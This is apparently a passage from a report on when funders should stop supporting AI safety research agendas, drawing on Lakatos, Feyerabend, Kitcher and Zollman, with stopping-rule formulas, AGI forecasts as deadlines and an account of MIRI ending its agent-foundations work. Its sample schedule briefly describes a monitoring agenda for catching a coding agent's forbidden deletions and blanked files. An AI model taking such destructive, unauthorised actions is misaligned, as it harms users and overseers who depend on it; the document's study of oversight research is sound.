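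In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn published data from 14 countries in which average IQ scores had risen by 5 to 25 points in one generation. The higher-scoring groups were the children or grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so genetic differences could not explain the gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this put the supposedly degenerating environmentalist programme in the lead, and calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's method.

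The reversal needs qualification. Flynn showed that something in the environment can produce large differences between groups, but not what causes any particular difference between groups living at the same time. Environmental researchers had not predicted the gains either, so they would have earned little credit under Lakatos's original rule. They would earn more under Zahar's amendment, because nobody had designed the environmental programme to explain rising scores.

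Lakatos could reply that he always allowed for comebacks. That defends his theory, but it wouldn't have helped a funder who closed an environmental research group in 1974 on Urbach's advice. His criteria measure what researchers have found so far, which depends partly on where they have looked. Armies and test publishers already held some of the old scores that Flynn later used, but few people had thought to compare them across generations.

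Reviewers can also make the opposite error. Sparse autoencoders looked progressive in mid-2024 because their supporters had made and confirmed many new predictions, mostly with measures that turned out to be easy to satisfy. A reviewer can guard against both errors by asking what easily obtained evidence nobody has looked at yet. That evidence was old test scores for the environmental programme and a comparison with random directions for autoencoders. Having a supporter and a critic answer the questions separately also helps, because people notice an ad hoc excuse more quickly when the other side makes it.

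### Preregistration and evidence norms

The questions about plans, new predictions and public failures are hard to answer unless the team wrote these down at the time. The best-known remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and method before they run the study. In psychology, some journals also review the plan and agree to publish the study whatever it finds. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Researchers may use the format for riskier ideas, so the gap doesn't measure bias toward positive results exactly, but a gap this large is still evidence of it.

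Preregistration proves less in AI research than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years, but a team can often run a machine-learning experiment in an afternoon, look at the result and then register the prediction. To prevent this, the team could predict results for an unreleased model, or for test data that someone else keeps secret. Registering every small experiment would waste a lot of time, so it makes more sense to let researchers explore a young agenda freely and register only the tests meant to decide whether it continues.

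Navaie's proposed code for alignment research goes much further. It has eight principles, a three-level scoring scheme, and rules for disclosing dangerous or commercially sensitive results. Of the ten papers Navaie assessed, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results and only one met the standard for transparency. In a separate trial of the scoring scheme on eight papers, agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Almost none of those papers listed their uncertainties in a structured way or quantified the remaining risk.

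The agreement figure shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, at least to a handful of papers, but not that papers with high scores are more likely to be right, which is what a funder would want to know. Navaie has preregistered a larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders, but it will measure how common good practices are, so the link to accuracy will still need testing. Someone could test it by scoring papers now and checking in a few years which of their claims have held up.

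The full code would be a lot of work for three people exploring a new idea, but they could adopt the parts that take the least work, such as dated predictions, a public list of failed tests and a clear statement of what remains uncertain. Teams will do this more readily if they benefit from it, and there are some signs that they do. In the discussion where Marks criticised DeepMind's experiment, a forum curator promoted the team's post partly because it reported negative results.

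Weak baselines repeatedly misled Kantamneni and colleagues, and neither preregistration nor a code of conduct would have solved that problem. A team can register a comparison with a weak baseline and follow its plan perfectly. The registration should therefore name the baseline method, and a sceptic who would like the agenda to fail should choose it.

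## Setting a date for the protection to end

Feyerabend dedicated *Against Method* to Lakatos, "Friend and Fellow-Anarchist", joking that Lakatos claimed to defend law and order in science but had no way to enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the dilemma behind the joke. If scientists have to abandon a degenerating programme after a set time, they will abandon some that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos accused Popper of making. If there is no set time, Lakatos's standards rule nothing out, because supporters can always say that the recovery is still to come.

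Choosing a limit is hard because a negative result can take many years to explain. In his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave, Feyerabend mentions the physicist D. C. Miller, whose repetition of a famous ether experiment gave results that conflicted with relativity. Nobody explained them satisfactorily for about 25 years, and Lorentz had given up in despair long before then.

Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising anyone. He would say which programme had done better so far, and scientists could work on whichever they liked as long as they admitted its record. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini reconstructs the argument as an imaginary dialogue, with notes on where each man made his points. One example in the dialogue is Augustin Fresnel, who took up the wave theory of light in the early nineteenth century, when it was not clearly the best theory available. His work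 made it the best, so a rule requiring everyone to work on the leading theory would have stopped him.

Judging a research programme without advising what to do about it doesn't help a funder, who has to decide whether to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest them. Lakatos didn't limit himself to appraisal, since he also wanted research foundations to refuse money to degenerating programmes. He saw drafts of Feyerabend's argument over about six years and threatened to demolish it, but his surviving letters contain no developed answer. The encyclopedia calls the dilemma an open problem.

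Motterlini also describes a less direct kind of time limit. Lakatos thought it useless to decide in advance that a programme must end at its thirtieth or fiftieth failed version. He preferred to reject a programme once a rival had explained everything it explained and gone on to discover more. This works only if some rival is doing well. Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology*, apply the test to string theory, which tries to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings. Its supporters had hoped to derive the constants of nature from it but failed, and some responded by proposing a vast number of universes with different constants. Johansson and Matsubara judge the theory degenerating by Lakatos's criterion, but say he would not have told physicists to drop it, because it had no progressive rival. Several problems in AI safety may be in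 the same state, and a funder who waits for a successful rival before ending an agenda's protection could wait indefinitely.

A funder has an easier problem than Lakatos had. He wanted standards of rationality for all of science, so a single programme that recovered after the limit would be a counterexample. A funder only has to decide when to stop funding one agenda. The funder can do that without judging the agenda's supporters irrational, and can reverse the decision later. Some sound agendas will still lose their funding, but the funder can estimate how many and decide whether that is acceptable.

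### Agendas that nobody can test yet

Some agendas have no results because nobody can run the tests. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that it is unfair to call such a programme degenerating and misleading to call it progressive. He calls it stagnant, meaning that nobody can currently judge its prospects. A stagnant programme meets four criteria:

1. It has gone without empirical progress for so long that its own researchers regard this as a problem.
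2. No rival is making progress on the same questions.
3. The obstacle is outside the researchers' control, such as equipment that nobody can build or afford. Wrong predictions, bad methods and badly posed problems don't count.
4. The work is too important to abandon.

The first criterion requires a rough sense of how long is too long. Branahl leaves this to each discipline and gives no number, because "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins." He also excludes fields that have plenty of data but no theory that explains it, since the theories there are failing and researchers can find that out.

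Suppose a team wants to supervise AI systems that do research better than any human team, and says it cannot test its method until such systems exist. Its agenda may well meet the third criterion, because the obstacle is real and the team can't remove it. But the team should have to say which ability it is waiting for and how anyone would measure it. If it names a new ability each time a stronger model arrives, its method is probably the obstacle.

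The second criterion is harder to meet. AI safety has dozens of lines of work, and some of them address the same danger with methods that people can test now. If researchers are steadily getting better at monitoring today's AI agents, a monitoring agenda that can't be tested is falling behind. But Branahl allows several programmes to be stagnant at once when the same obstacle blocks them all, and this may be true of most work on systems far more capable than people.

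The other two criteria work poorly for AI safety. The field is too young to have a settled sense of how long results should take. Branahl's signs of importance include continued funding and a new generation of researchers, so a funder who used them would support an agenda partly because other funders do.

Most agendas whose researchers say they are waiting are therefore only partly stagnant. Debate researchers, for instance, have run many tests with human judges and weaker models, some with bad results. They can't now call the whole agenda untestable, though they could fairly say that no one can yet test whether debate will work with debaters far beyond human ability.

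Waiting until a test becomes possible is riskier in AI safety than in physics, where a researcher who waits fifty years for a bigger particle accelerator loses only time. The models that make a safety test possible may be the same ones that make the method necessary, so a team that waits for them could get its first results too late for anyone to use. A funder should usually pay such a team to build a weaker test that it can run now, or shelve the agenda cheaply until the models arrive.

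### A stopping rule

Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her keys are in the kitchen. The longer she looks there without finding them, the less likely they are to be there, and at some point she should try another room. When to leave depends on how likely the keys were to be in the kitchen to begin with, how quickly she would have found them if they were there, how much she needs them, and what else she could do with the time.

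A funder can treat an agenda in the same way, using four numbers:

- **p** is the probability that the agenda is sound when the clock starts.
- **λ** is the rate at which a sound agenda succeeds. If λ is 0.3 a year, a sound agenda has about a 26% chance of succeeding in the first year and takes 3.3 years on average.
- **V** is the value of success.
- **c** is the cost of a year's work, including whatever the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere.

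An unsound agenda never succeeds in this model. After t years without success, the odds that the agenda is sound are:

**odds = p/(1 − p) × e^(−λt)**

Another year is worth roughly the probability that the agenda is sound, times λ, times V. The funder should stop when this falls to c. Solving for t gives:

**t = ln[ p/(1 − p) × (λV/c − 1) ] / λ**

If the answer is zero or negative, or the quantity in square brackets is, the agenda isn't worth starting.

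If p = 0.2, λ = 0.3 and V = 50c, the funder should stop when the probability that the agenda is sound falls to 1 in 15, since 1/15 × 0.3 × 50c = c. That takes 4.2 years. The next table gives the stopping time in years for other values of λ and V, with p still at 0.2.

| Rate of success (λ) | Average wait if sound | V = 50c | V = 200c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0 | 16.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0 | 15.6 |
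| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 1 year | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Researchers often argue that they need more time because their kind of work is slow. The table shows that slowness can justify more patience, but can also be a reason not to fund the work at all. If a sound agenda would take ten years on average to succeed, two years without success is weak evidence against it, but each year is also less likely to produce anything. If success is worth 200 times a year's cost, the first effect is larger and the funder should wait 15.6 years. If success is worth only 50 times a year's cost, the first year's work is worth just what it costs, and the funder should spend the money elsewhere.

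A funder can also use the rule to calculate what share of sound agendas it will end too early. With λ at 0.3, that share is 29% when V is 50c and 7% when V is 200c. Feyerabend was right that any time limit will cut off some sound agendas. A funder who finds 29% too high implicitly values success at more than 50c and should raise V.

The calculation can account for a rival agenda through c, which is close to what Lakatos had in mind when he compared programmes. If the same people's work on another agenda could produce twice as much value as it costs, c doubles, and the 4.2 years fall to 1.6.

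A failed test can bring the date forward. The failure of the hypothetical lie-detecting probe divided the odds on that agenda by 2.2. With λ at 0.3, that has the same effect as 2.6 years without success. The funder should make this adjustment only for an unusually informative test. The formula already allows for an ordinary run of disappointing results, so counting them again would end the protection too soon.

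The money part of c is the only input close to being known. A funder can get a rough p by asking people outside the team. V is mostly a guess, but a large error in it does limited harm. With λ at 0.3, multiplying V by four only about doubles the wait. Errors in p matter more. If p is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the wait falls from 4.2 years to 1.5.

The least reliable estimate is λ, the rate at which sound agendas succeed. Nobody has measured it for AI safety, and the famous theories that recovered from early failures took anywhere from three years to nearly three centuries. The rate also changes over time. While nobody can test an agenda, λ is close to zero, so the odds that the agenda is sound hardly fall as it waits, but a year's funding also achieves very little. This is a reason to shelve a stagnant agenda without counting the delay against it.

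A funder can estimate λ better by asking the team, before work starts, how likely a named success would be within a year if the central idea is right. Suppose the team says 50%, and gives the same answer in each of the next two years. After three years without success, the odds that the idea is right have fallen by a factor of eight, so a starting probability of 0.2 has dropped to about 0.03. The team can't claim at that point that it always expected the work to take decades. Asking also discourages exaggeration, because a team that promises quick success makes its agenda look more valuable at first but gets less time to deliver.

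### Forecasts as deadlines

A method for controlling very capable AI systems may be worth little if it arrives after developers have built them, but this report has so far treated success as equally valuable whenever it comes. The funder therefore also has to guess when developers will need the method and how long it will take to turn a successful result into something they can use. Two years is a reasonable guess for the second.

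Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ by almost two decades. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

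These dates are for different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The institute's definition requires a system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI's date is a target, which a company has reasons to set early. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so 2050 may be too late an estimate.

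Suppose three agendas start in January 2027, each with p at 0.2, and a successful method takes two years to put into use. Without a deadline, a fairly quick agenda with V at 50c would run for 4.2 years, a quick one with V at 200c for 9.0, and a slow one with V at 200c for 15.6. If developers need the method by October 2032, it has to succeed by October 2030, so all three agendas have to stop within three years and nine months. If developers need it by 2050, the deadline doesn't affect how long any of them runs. If they need it by March 2028, none is worth starting, because the method would have had to succeed by March 2026.

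An early deadline hurts slow agendas most. Within three years and nine months, a sound agenda with λ = 0.3 has about a 68% chance of success, compared with about 31% for one with λ = 0.1.

A funder who doesn't know which forecast to believe can still make a plan. Suppose the funder thinks 2032 and 2050 are equally likely. After October 2030, success is worth half as much on average, because there is an even chance that it will come too late. For the quick agenda with V at 50c, another year would then be worth about 0.6c, so the funder should stop. For the one with V at 200c, it would be worth more than 2c, so the funder should continue and look again in 2032, when it should be much clearer whether the earlier forecast was right.

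The assumption that success is worthless after the deadline is too strict for some agendas. A better way to detect lies, for example, would probably still be useful after the first very capable system appeared, as long as people could still use it. For other agendas the deadline is too late, because AI systems can cause serious harm well before they match people at everything. A funder should therefore ask each team which decision its method is meant to inform, and use the expected date of that decision as the deadline.

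### How MIRI ended two lines of research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit founded in 2000, has ended support for two of its own research agendas. The first, agent foundations, was its main focus from 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to the second, a more engineering-heavy set of projects that looked for a way other than the usual machine learning methods to build AI that people could align. MIRI ended the two agendas at different times and for different reasons, though people sometimes treat them as one long failure.

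In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the projects MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, so the Duhem problem remained unsolved after three years. He stopped the projects anyway, partly because they were going too slowly. He argued that the field was working under a deadline, and that when progress is slow enough it is better to switch to something with a real chance of being ready in time. His argument is a verbal version of the stopping rule with a low λ and an early deadline.

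A year earlier, MIRI had reported "steady progress" on these projects while admitting disappointment with the concrete results. An outside reviewer should be wary of that combination, because researchers can feel that they understand a problem better each month without getting closer to solving it. MIRI dropped the work gradually. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the projects, and others explored new ideas. In the statement, MIRI acknowledges that the rescue attempt took time away from looking for better plans.

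MIRI had kept most of this research private, so outsiders could not work out which of Soares's three explanations was right or take over the part that might have been sound. Secrecy may have been justified if the ideas could have helped people build dangerous systems, but it made MIRI's decision to stop nearly final.

Agent foundations lasted longer. In 2020 MIRI named Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, as some of its most interesting public work. MIRI kept supporting the agenda on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024), its new chief executive announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical alignment work would pay off in time unless governments slowed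 AI development down, and it had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. According to *MIRI updates*, the agent foundations team, which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored", left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers.

By then MIRI had supported agent foundations for eleven years, four of them as its main focus. In its statements, MIRI doesn't mention a failed prediction that led it to end this support. The time left before AGI seems to have mattered more. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI, or 2032. (The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one estimate of 52.) Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could agree with MIRI about how fast the research was going and still think it deserved another decade.

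One member of MIRI's staff dissented from the decision in a footnote to the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theory for safety standards. This proposal is reasonable, but it gives the research a new purpose, so a funder should judge it as a new agenda. A commenter on the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. The commenter gave no evidence for either claim, though the departure of a well-known sponsor could plausibly discourage researchers.

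Other defenders carried on with the work. *ALTER Israel 2024 mid-year update* (2024) says that a sister project had hired Alex Appel and another researcher for mathematical work on AI safety while MIRI was moving away from it. Appel had earlier helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly right. MIRI had praised the theory in 2020. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, announced that he was returning to his research although he had not yet found funding for it.

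MIRI had good reasons to want agent foundations to succeed, so its loss of hope is stronger evidence against the agenda than a rival's criticism would be. But MIRI was also pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment, so its decision is weak evidence that agent foundations was worse than the alternatives. A funder that had more hope for the field, or a later deadline, could reasonably have taken over the agenda.

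The way it ended also took the researchers away from their work. Demski writes that the decision process used up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and that applying for grants and jobs took up more afterwards. MIRI doesn't mention a date or result fixed in advance in either of its statements. Agreeing on these earlier would have made the decision quicker, and the team could have started looking for money before its salaries stopped.

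### Whether automated research shortens the wait

AI systems can now do some of the work of testing an agenda, which could make tests faster (a higher λ) or cheaper (a lower c). The effect on a funder's patience depends on whether speed or cost changes, and on how valuable success would be.

If AI agents make a slow agenda three times as fast, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 while p stays at 0.2, the funder's maximum wait falls from 15.6 years to 9.0 when V is 200c. When V is 50c, an agenda that was not worth starting becomes worth supporting for up to 4.2 years. Cheaper testing can justify protecting an agenda for longer with less money. In the 50c case, if λ stays at 0.3 but the annual cost falls to a quarter, the maximum wait rises from 4.2 years to 9.0, while the most the funder could spend falls from 4.2 to about 2.2 times the old annual cost.

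How much of this is already happening depends on the kind of research. In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents could try a training method, see its benchmark scores and try again without waiting for a person to judge each attempt. Teams whose agendas have a trustworthy score of this kind should now get results much sooner, and any team that still asks for five years to run such tests should explain why.

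Research without such a score is harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and newer models have come out since, but the results suggest that people will still have to decide which experiments are worth running and whether the answers mean anything. Conceptual work such as agent foundations consists mostly of that kind of judgement, so automation has probably shortened the wait least for the agendas that were already slowest.

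Automated tests also make negative results harder to interpret, because an agent can repeat one bug in every run, and even fifty failures caused by the same bug would not refute the method. Before the tests begin, the agent should have to find an effect that somebody planted. A person who knows the method should then check at least a few of the runs.

The same tools can also speed up the development of more capable AI. If they double the speed of safety research but halve the time until the deadline, a team will get as much done before the deadline as it would have without them. A funder who raises λ because of automation should check whether the deadline should move too.

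### A sample schedule

In the agenda where a coding agent forecasts its own actions, the forecasts caught fewer forbidden deletions than a simple filter. Suppose the funder therefore now gives the agenda a 10% chance of being sound, puts λ at 0.3 and V at 100c, and expects developers to need the method by October 2032. The formula gives a limit of 3.9 years. The deadline sets a slightly earlier one, so a grant that starts in January 2027 should end by October 2030.

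Success here means the forecasts catch at least half of the harmful actions a developer's other monitors miss, without too many false alarms. The milestones are smaller steps towards success. The last column gives the probability that the agenda is sound if time has passed without success and nothing else has changed.

| Review date | Milestone | Probability that the agenda is sound |
|---|---|---|
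| January 2027 | The team writes down its central claim, the filter it has to beat and its chance of success each year | 10% |
| January 2028 | A larger agent's forecasts catch at least as many forbidden deletions as the filter | 8% |
| January 2029 | The forecasts catch files overwritten with blanks, in tests that a sceptic designed | 6% |
| January 2030 | A second team gets the same result with a different agent | 4% |
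| October 2030 | Funding ends unless the agenda has succeeded | 3% |

If the team reaches a milestone, the funder should raise its estimate of the probability that the agenda is sound. The grant should still end by October 2030 unless the deadline moves back, but a good result may justify spending more each year until then. If the larger agent also fails, the team can no longer blame the agent's size, and the funder should lower its estimate by more than the table does. If the team misses both of the first two milestones, the grant should normally end in January 2029.

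If the grant is due to end early, the team may ask for more time, but an extension should require new evidence, such as a prediction that came true or a test that turned out to be faulty. A new explanation for an old failure isn't enough. Someone outside the team should approve any extension, and the written record should keep the original date next to the new one.

The funder should set aside the last few months of the grant for ending the work. The team can use that time to publish its failed tests, store its code and data where other people can use them, and look for other jobs or funding.

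Stopping is easier to accept if people know what would restart the work. For this agenda, any of these would be a good reason to look again:

- A new agent meets a requirement that the team wrote down before it closed, such as taking the same action in 95% of repeated runs of a task.
- Somebody shows that an important failed test could not have detected success.
- The cost of a year's work falls to a quarter, and there is still time to use the result.
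- The deadline moves back, because forecasts change or governments slow AI development down.
- The rival monitors stop working on newer agents.

The funder should then put the new figures into the same formula and treat the agenda like any other applicant. Once the team has gone, nobody is likely to notice when a condition has been met, so the funder can ask one person to check the list every January. For most closed agendas, this should take less than an hour.

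## Dividing the risk among researchers and funders

If every funder used the same stopping rule with the same estimates, they would all drop a struggling agenda at the same time. Each decision could be sensible by itself, but together they would leave nobody working on an idea that had some chance of being right.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with an invented example from the history of chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the phlogiston theory of burning has a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry has 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two probabilities. If every chemist works on whichever theory is more probable, the whole profession switches theories as soon as the news arrives. Kitcher thinks that anyone responsible for chemistry as a whole would want some chemists to switch more slowly. In real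 life, Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston long after nearly everyone else had given it up. That was probably unreasonable, but Kitcher thinks it was good for chemistry that a few people gave the theory every chance to succeed.

Separating belief from pursuit doesn't fully solve the problem. As Kitcher points out, a chemist who wants to find the truth and has no colleagues should both believe the likelier theory and work on it. Working on the less likely theory makes sense only if others are already working on its rival.

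### Twenty researchers and two methods

In Kitcher's simplest model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is:

**p × (1 − e^(−kn))**

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff, and k measures how much difference each person makes. Returns diminish, so each new person adds less than the one before. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work. If p₁ belongs to the better method and p₂ to the other, a field of N people has the best chance of success when the number working on the better method is:

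**(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k**

Suppose 20 researchers want to be able to tell when an AI system is lying. They could train probes on its activations or cross-examine it. Let p be 0.5 for probes and 0.3 for cross-examination, and let k be 0.2 for both. If all 20 work on probes, they have a 49% chance of success. Under the formula, the best split is 11 people on probes and 9 on cross-examination, which raises the chance to 70%. Splitting helps because the twentieth person on probes adds only 0.2 percentage points, while the first person on cross-examination adds more than 5.

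Now suppose cross-examination fails several tests and its p drops to 0.05. Even if all 20 researchers agree that probes are ten times as promising, the formula still assigns four of them to cross-examination. This raises the chance of success only from 49%, with no one on cross-examination, to 51%. Too much protection is worse than none, since the chance falls below 49% with nine or more people on cross-examination.

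The case for a long shot also depends on the size of the field. With 20 researchers, it is worth having one on cross-examination if its p is above about 0.01. With five, the threshold is about 0.22, because a fifth person on probes still adds a lot. Young fields are usually small and so have less room for long shots. This weakens the defense that a failed agenda belongs to a young field.

Kitcher uses a different curve for methods that need a critical mass of researchers. If a method needs ten people to reach its full chance of success, two people give it only about a tenth of that chance, and five give it half. Paying one or two researchers to continue such an agenda achieves very little, so a funder should either staff it adequately or shelve it.

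In Kitcher's calculations, the case for assigning people to the less promising option is weaker for rival theories than for rival methods. He assumes that a field with everyone working on a false theory loses as much as it would have gained from a true one. Suppose a true theory has a 70% chance of overcoming its problems if enough people work on it, and a divided field that settles the dispute gains 80% as much as one that backed the right theory from the start. The field should then divide its people only while the leading theory is less than 78% likely to be true.

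### Rewards for coming first

Researchers don't usually wait for somebody to assign them to a method. Kitcher asks what would happen if they cared only about winning a prize, and if everyone working on the successful method had an equal chance of getting it. Some of them would move to the less promising method because it was less crowded. In the example with 20 researchers, they stop moving at these points:

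| p for cross-examination | Everyone on probes | Best division | Division among prize-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49% | 11 and 9 (70%) | 14 and 6 (68%) |
| 0.05 | 49% | 16 and 4 (51%) | 20 and 0 (49%) |

When the weaker method is a decent second choice, researchers competing for a prize will divide themselves between the methods nearly as well as a central planner would divide them. Competition won't draw researchers to a long shot, because a lone researcher on cross-examination would have about a 0.9% chance of the prize, compared with 2.5% for staying with probes. An agenda that has just failed some tests is usually a long shot, so somebody will have to pay people to work on it.

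*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists credit a discovery only to whoever made it first, however close others were. Strevens treats this priority rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible.

*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Strevens assumes too much about whether findings can be replicated. The priority rule gives little or nothing to people who come second, so it discourages them from checking whether the winner was right. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) argues that the rule's effects also depend on how news of a discovery spreads, and that the rule can disadvantage some scientists. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) points out that institutions inside and outside science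 affect who works on what, so a field doesn't have to rely on an invisible hand.

The objection about replication matters most for AI safety. A team that shows why an agenda failed may save other people years of work, but it won't get credit for discovering something first. A team that repeats somebody else's failed test to check whether the test was fair will get even less credit.

### Groups that share every result

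Researchers can also abandon a good idea because they share unlucky early results too quickly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example in which four medical researchers choose between an old treatment that they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think it is probably better test it, while the other two use the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one.

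The new treatment is in fact better, but each test has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so there is a 16% chance that both do. If both do and the researchers share their results, everyone's odds that the new treatment is better fall to four-ninths of their previous value. Even the most optimistic researcher's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody tests the treatment again, so nobody finds out that the results were misleading. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to 0.56 and she would have run another test.

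Zollman then simulated larger groups on a computer. Each researcher starts with a random belief and repeats these steps:

1. Use whichever treatment seems better.
2. See the results, along with those of any neighbours in the network.
3. Update the belief with Bayes's theorem.

A simulation ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better. Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher has two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. He also tried a wheel, which is a ring plus one person whom everyone can see. Over 10,000 runs of each, groups in a ring chose the better treatment most often, and groups in a complete network least often. With ten researchers, the ring groups chose it in about 97% of runs and the complete networks in about 89%.

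Unlucky results reach fewer people in a sparse network such as the ring. In groups of six, about four times as many people switched treatments after a disappointing round in dense networks as in sparse ones. Good results also spread more slowly in sparse networks, so these groups took much longer to agree.

Stubbornness, like limited communication between researchers, can keep a research agenda from being abandoned too early. Researchers who start out nearly certain need to see more bad results before they give up, so they keep producing data that everyone else can use. But if researchers are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may never agree, however much evidence there is.

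### How narrow the effect is

Zollman's simulations don't justify less sharing among AI safety researchers. In them, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results for many other values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time and disappeared at 52.5%.

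The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977.

Restricting communication therefore helps only when few people are working on a problem, each has little data, and the options are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be strange to respond to a shortage of data by hiding some of it. They would rather have some researchers continue with the less promising option, or set a standard for how much data researchers need before rejecting a theory. Zollman has since accepted part of this criticism. In a survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), he writes that diversity helps with difficult problems but helps little with easy ones, and that it slows agreement.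 He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups of volunteers sometimes did better at hard search problems when they saw less of each other's work.

The best-known historical example of scientists going wrong by communicating too well is now in doubt. Most stomach ulcers come from a bacterium, but doctors spent decades blaming acid. According to the usual story, they gave up on bacteria because of a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. He had used a stain that doesn't show this kind well. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched the English-language research from the ten years before Palmer's study and concluded that doctors had already abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not replicate their results.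 Radomski and colleagues add that it may be hard to find any real case in which communicating too well led scientists astray.

The network models also leave out shared errors like the one Palmer's stain caused. In Zollman's simulations the errors are random, so anyone who keeps testing will probably find the truth. But if everyone uses the same faulty stain, more testing makes them more confident in the wrong answer. AI safety researchers face this danger whenever several teams test an agenda on the same small model or benchmark. They would gain more from varying their tests than from keeping the results to themselves.

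### Scientists who are slow to give up

In Zollman's model, researchers drop a treatment as soon as its probability falls below one half, but real scientists rarely abandon a line of work after one month of bad results. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja built versions of the model in which scientists keep working on a theory for some time after a rival overtakes it. They also changed how the theories improve and how scientists criticise one another. They concluded that the effect of dense communication depends heavily on such details, so no single communication network is best for science in general.

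The example of the four medical researchers shows why delay can help. Suppose the two who tested the new treatment had promised to continue for at least one more round whatever happened. After their two misleading results, the next round has a 36% chance of putting them both back above one half, and ten more rounds have about a 76% chance. If the new treatment were really worse, the chance with ten more rounds would be only about 13%. Delay allows more time to correct misleading early results, and everybody can still see all the data. The drawback is that if the treatment is worse, patients go on receiving it for ten rounds.

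Frey and Šešelja also worked with AnneMarie Borg and Christian Straßer on a model in which scientists exchange arguments. Zollman reports that the value of communication in this model depends partly on whether scientists will share criticism of their own position. This fits the experience with sparse autoencoders, whose supporters published some of the most useful negative results.

A funder can easily adopt a fixed delay, because a grant with an end date already sets one. The funder has to promise not to cancel the grant after the first bad result, and the researchers still have to share that result.

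### Where AI safety's people and money are

Public figures on the field's size and funding are rough and go out of date quickly. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety. Spread evenly over 50 agendas, they would number 12 per agenda. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research and planned to spend about $40 million on them.

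These totals don't show how many people work on each agenda, and the distribution is certainly uneven. Many of the researchers work at AI companies, where whole teams can change direction together, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did in 2025. Kitcher saw an advantage in this when a method needs a critical mass, because one person who switches to it achieves nothing, but a laboratory director who brings the whole staff can make it viable. However, one director can also remove most of the people working on an agenda in a week.

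Agent foundations, which MIRI stopped supporting in 2024, depends on a handful of people. Zollman's effect could be real in a group this small, because a few people with little evidence can easily discourage one another. The agenda is also small enough for a single funder to save.

### Product work and protected theory

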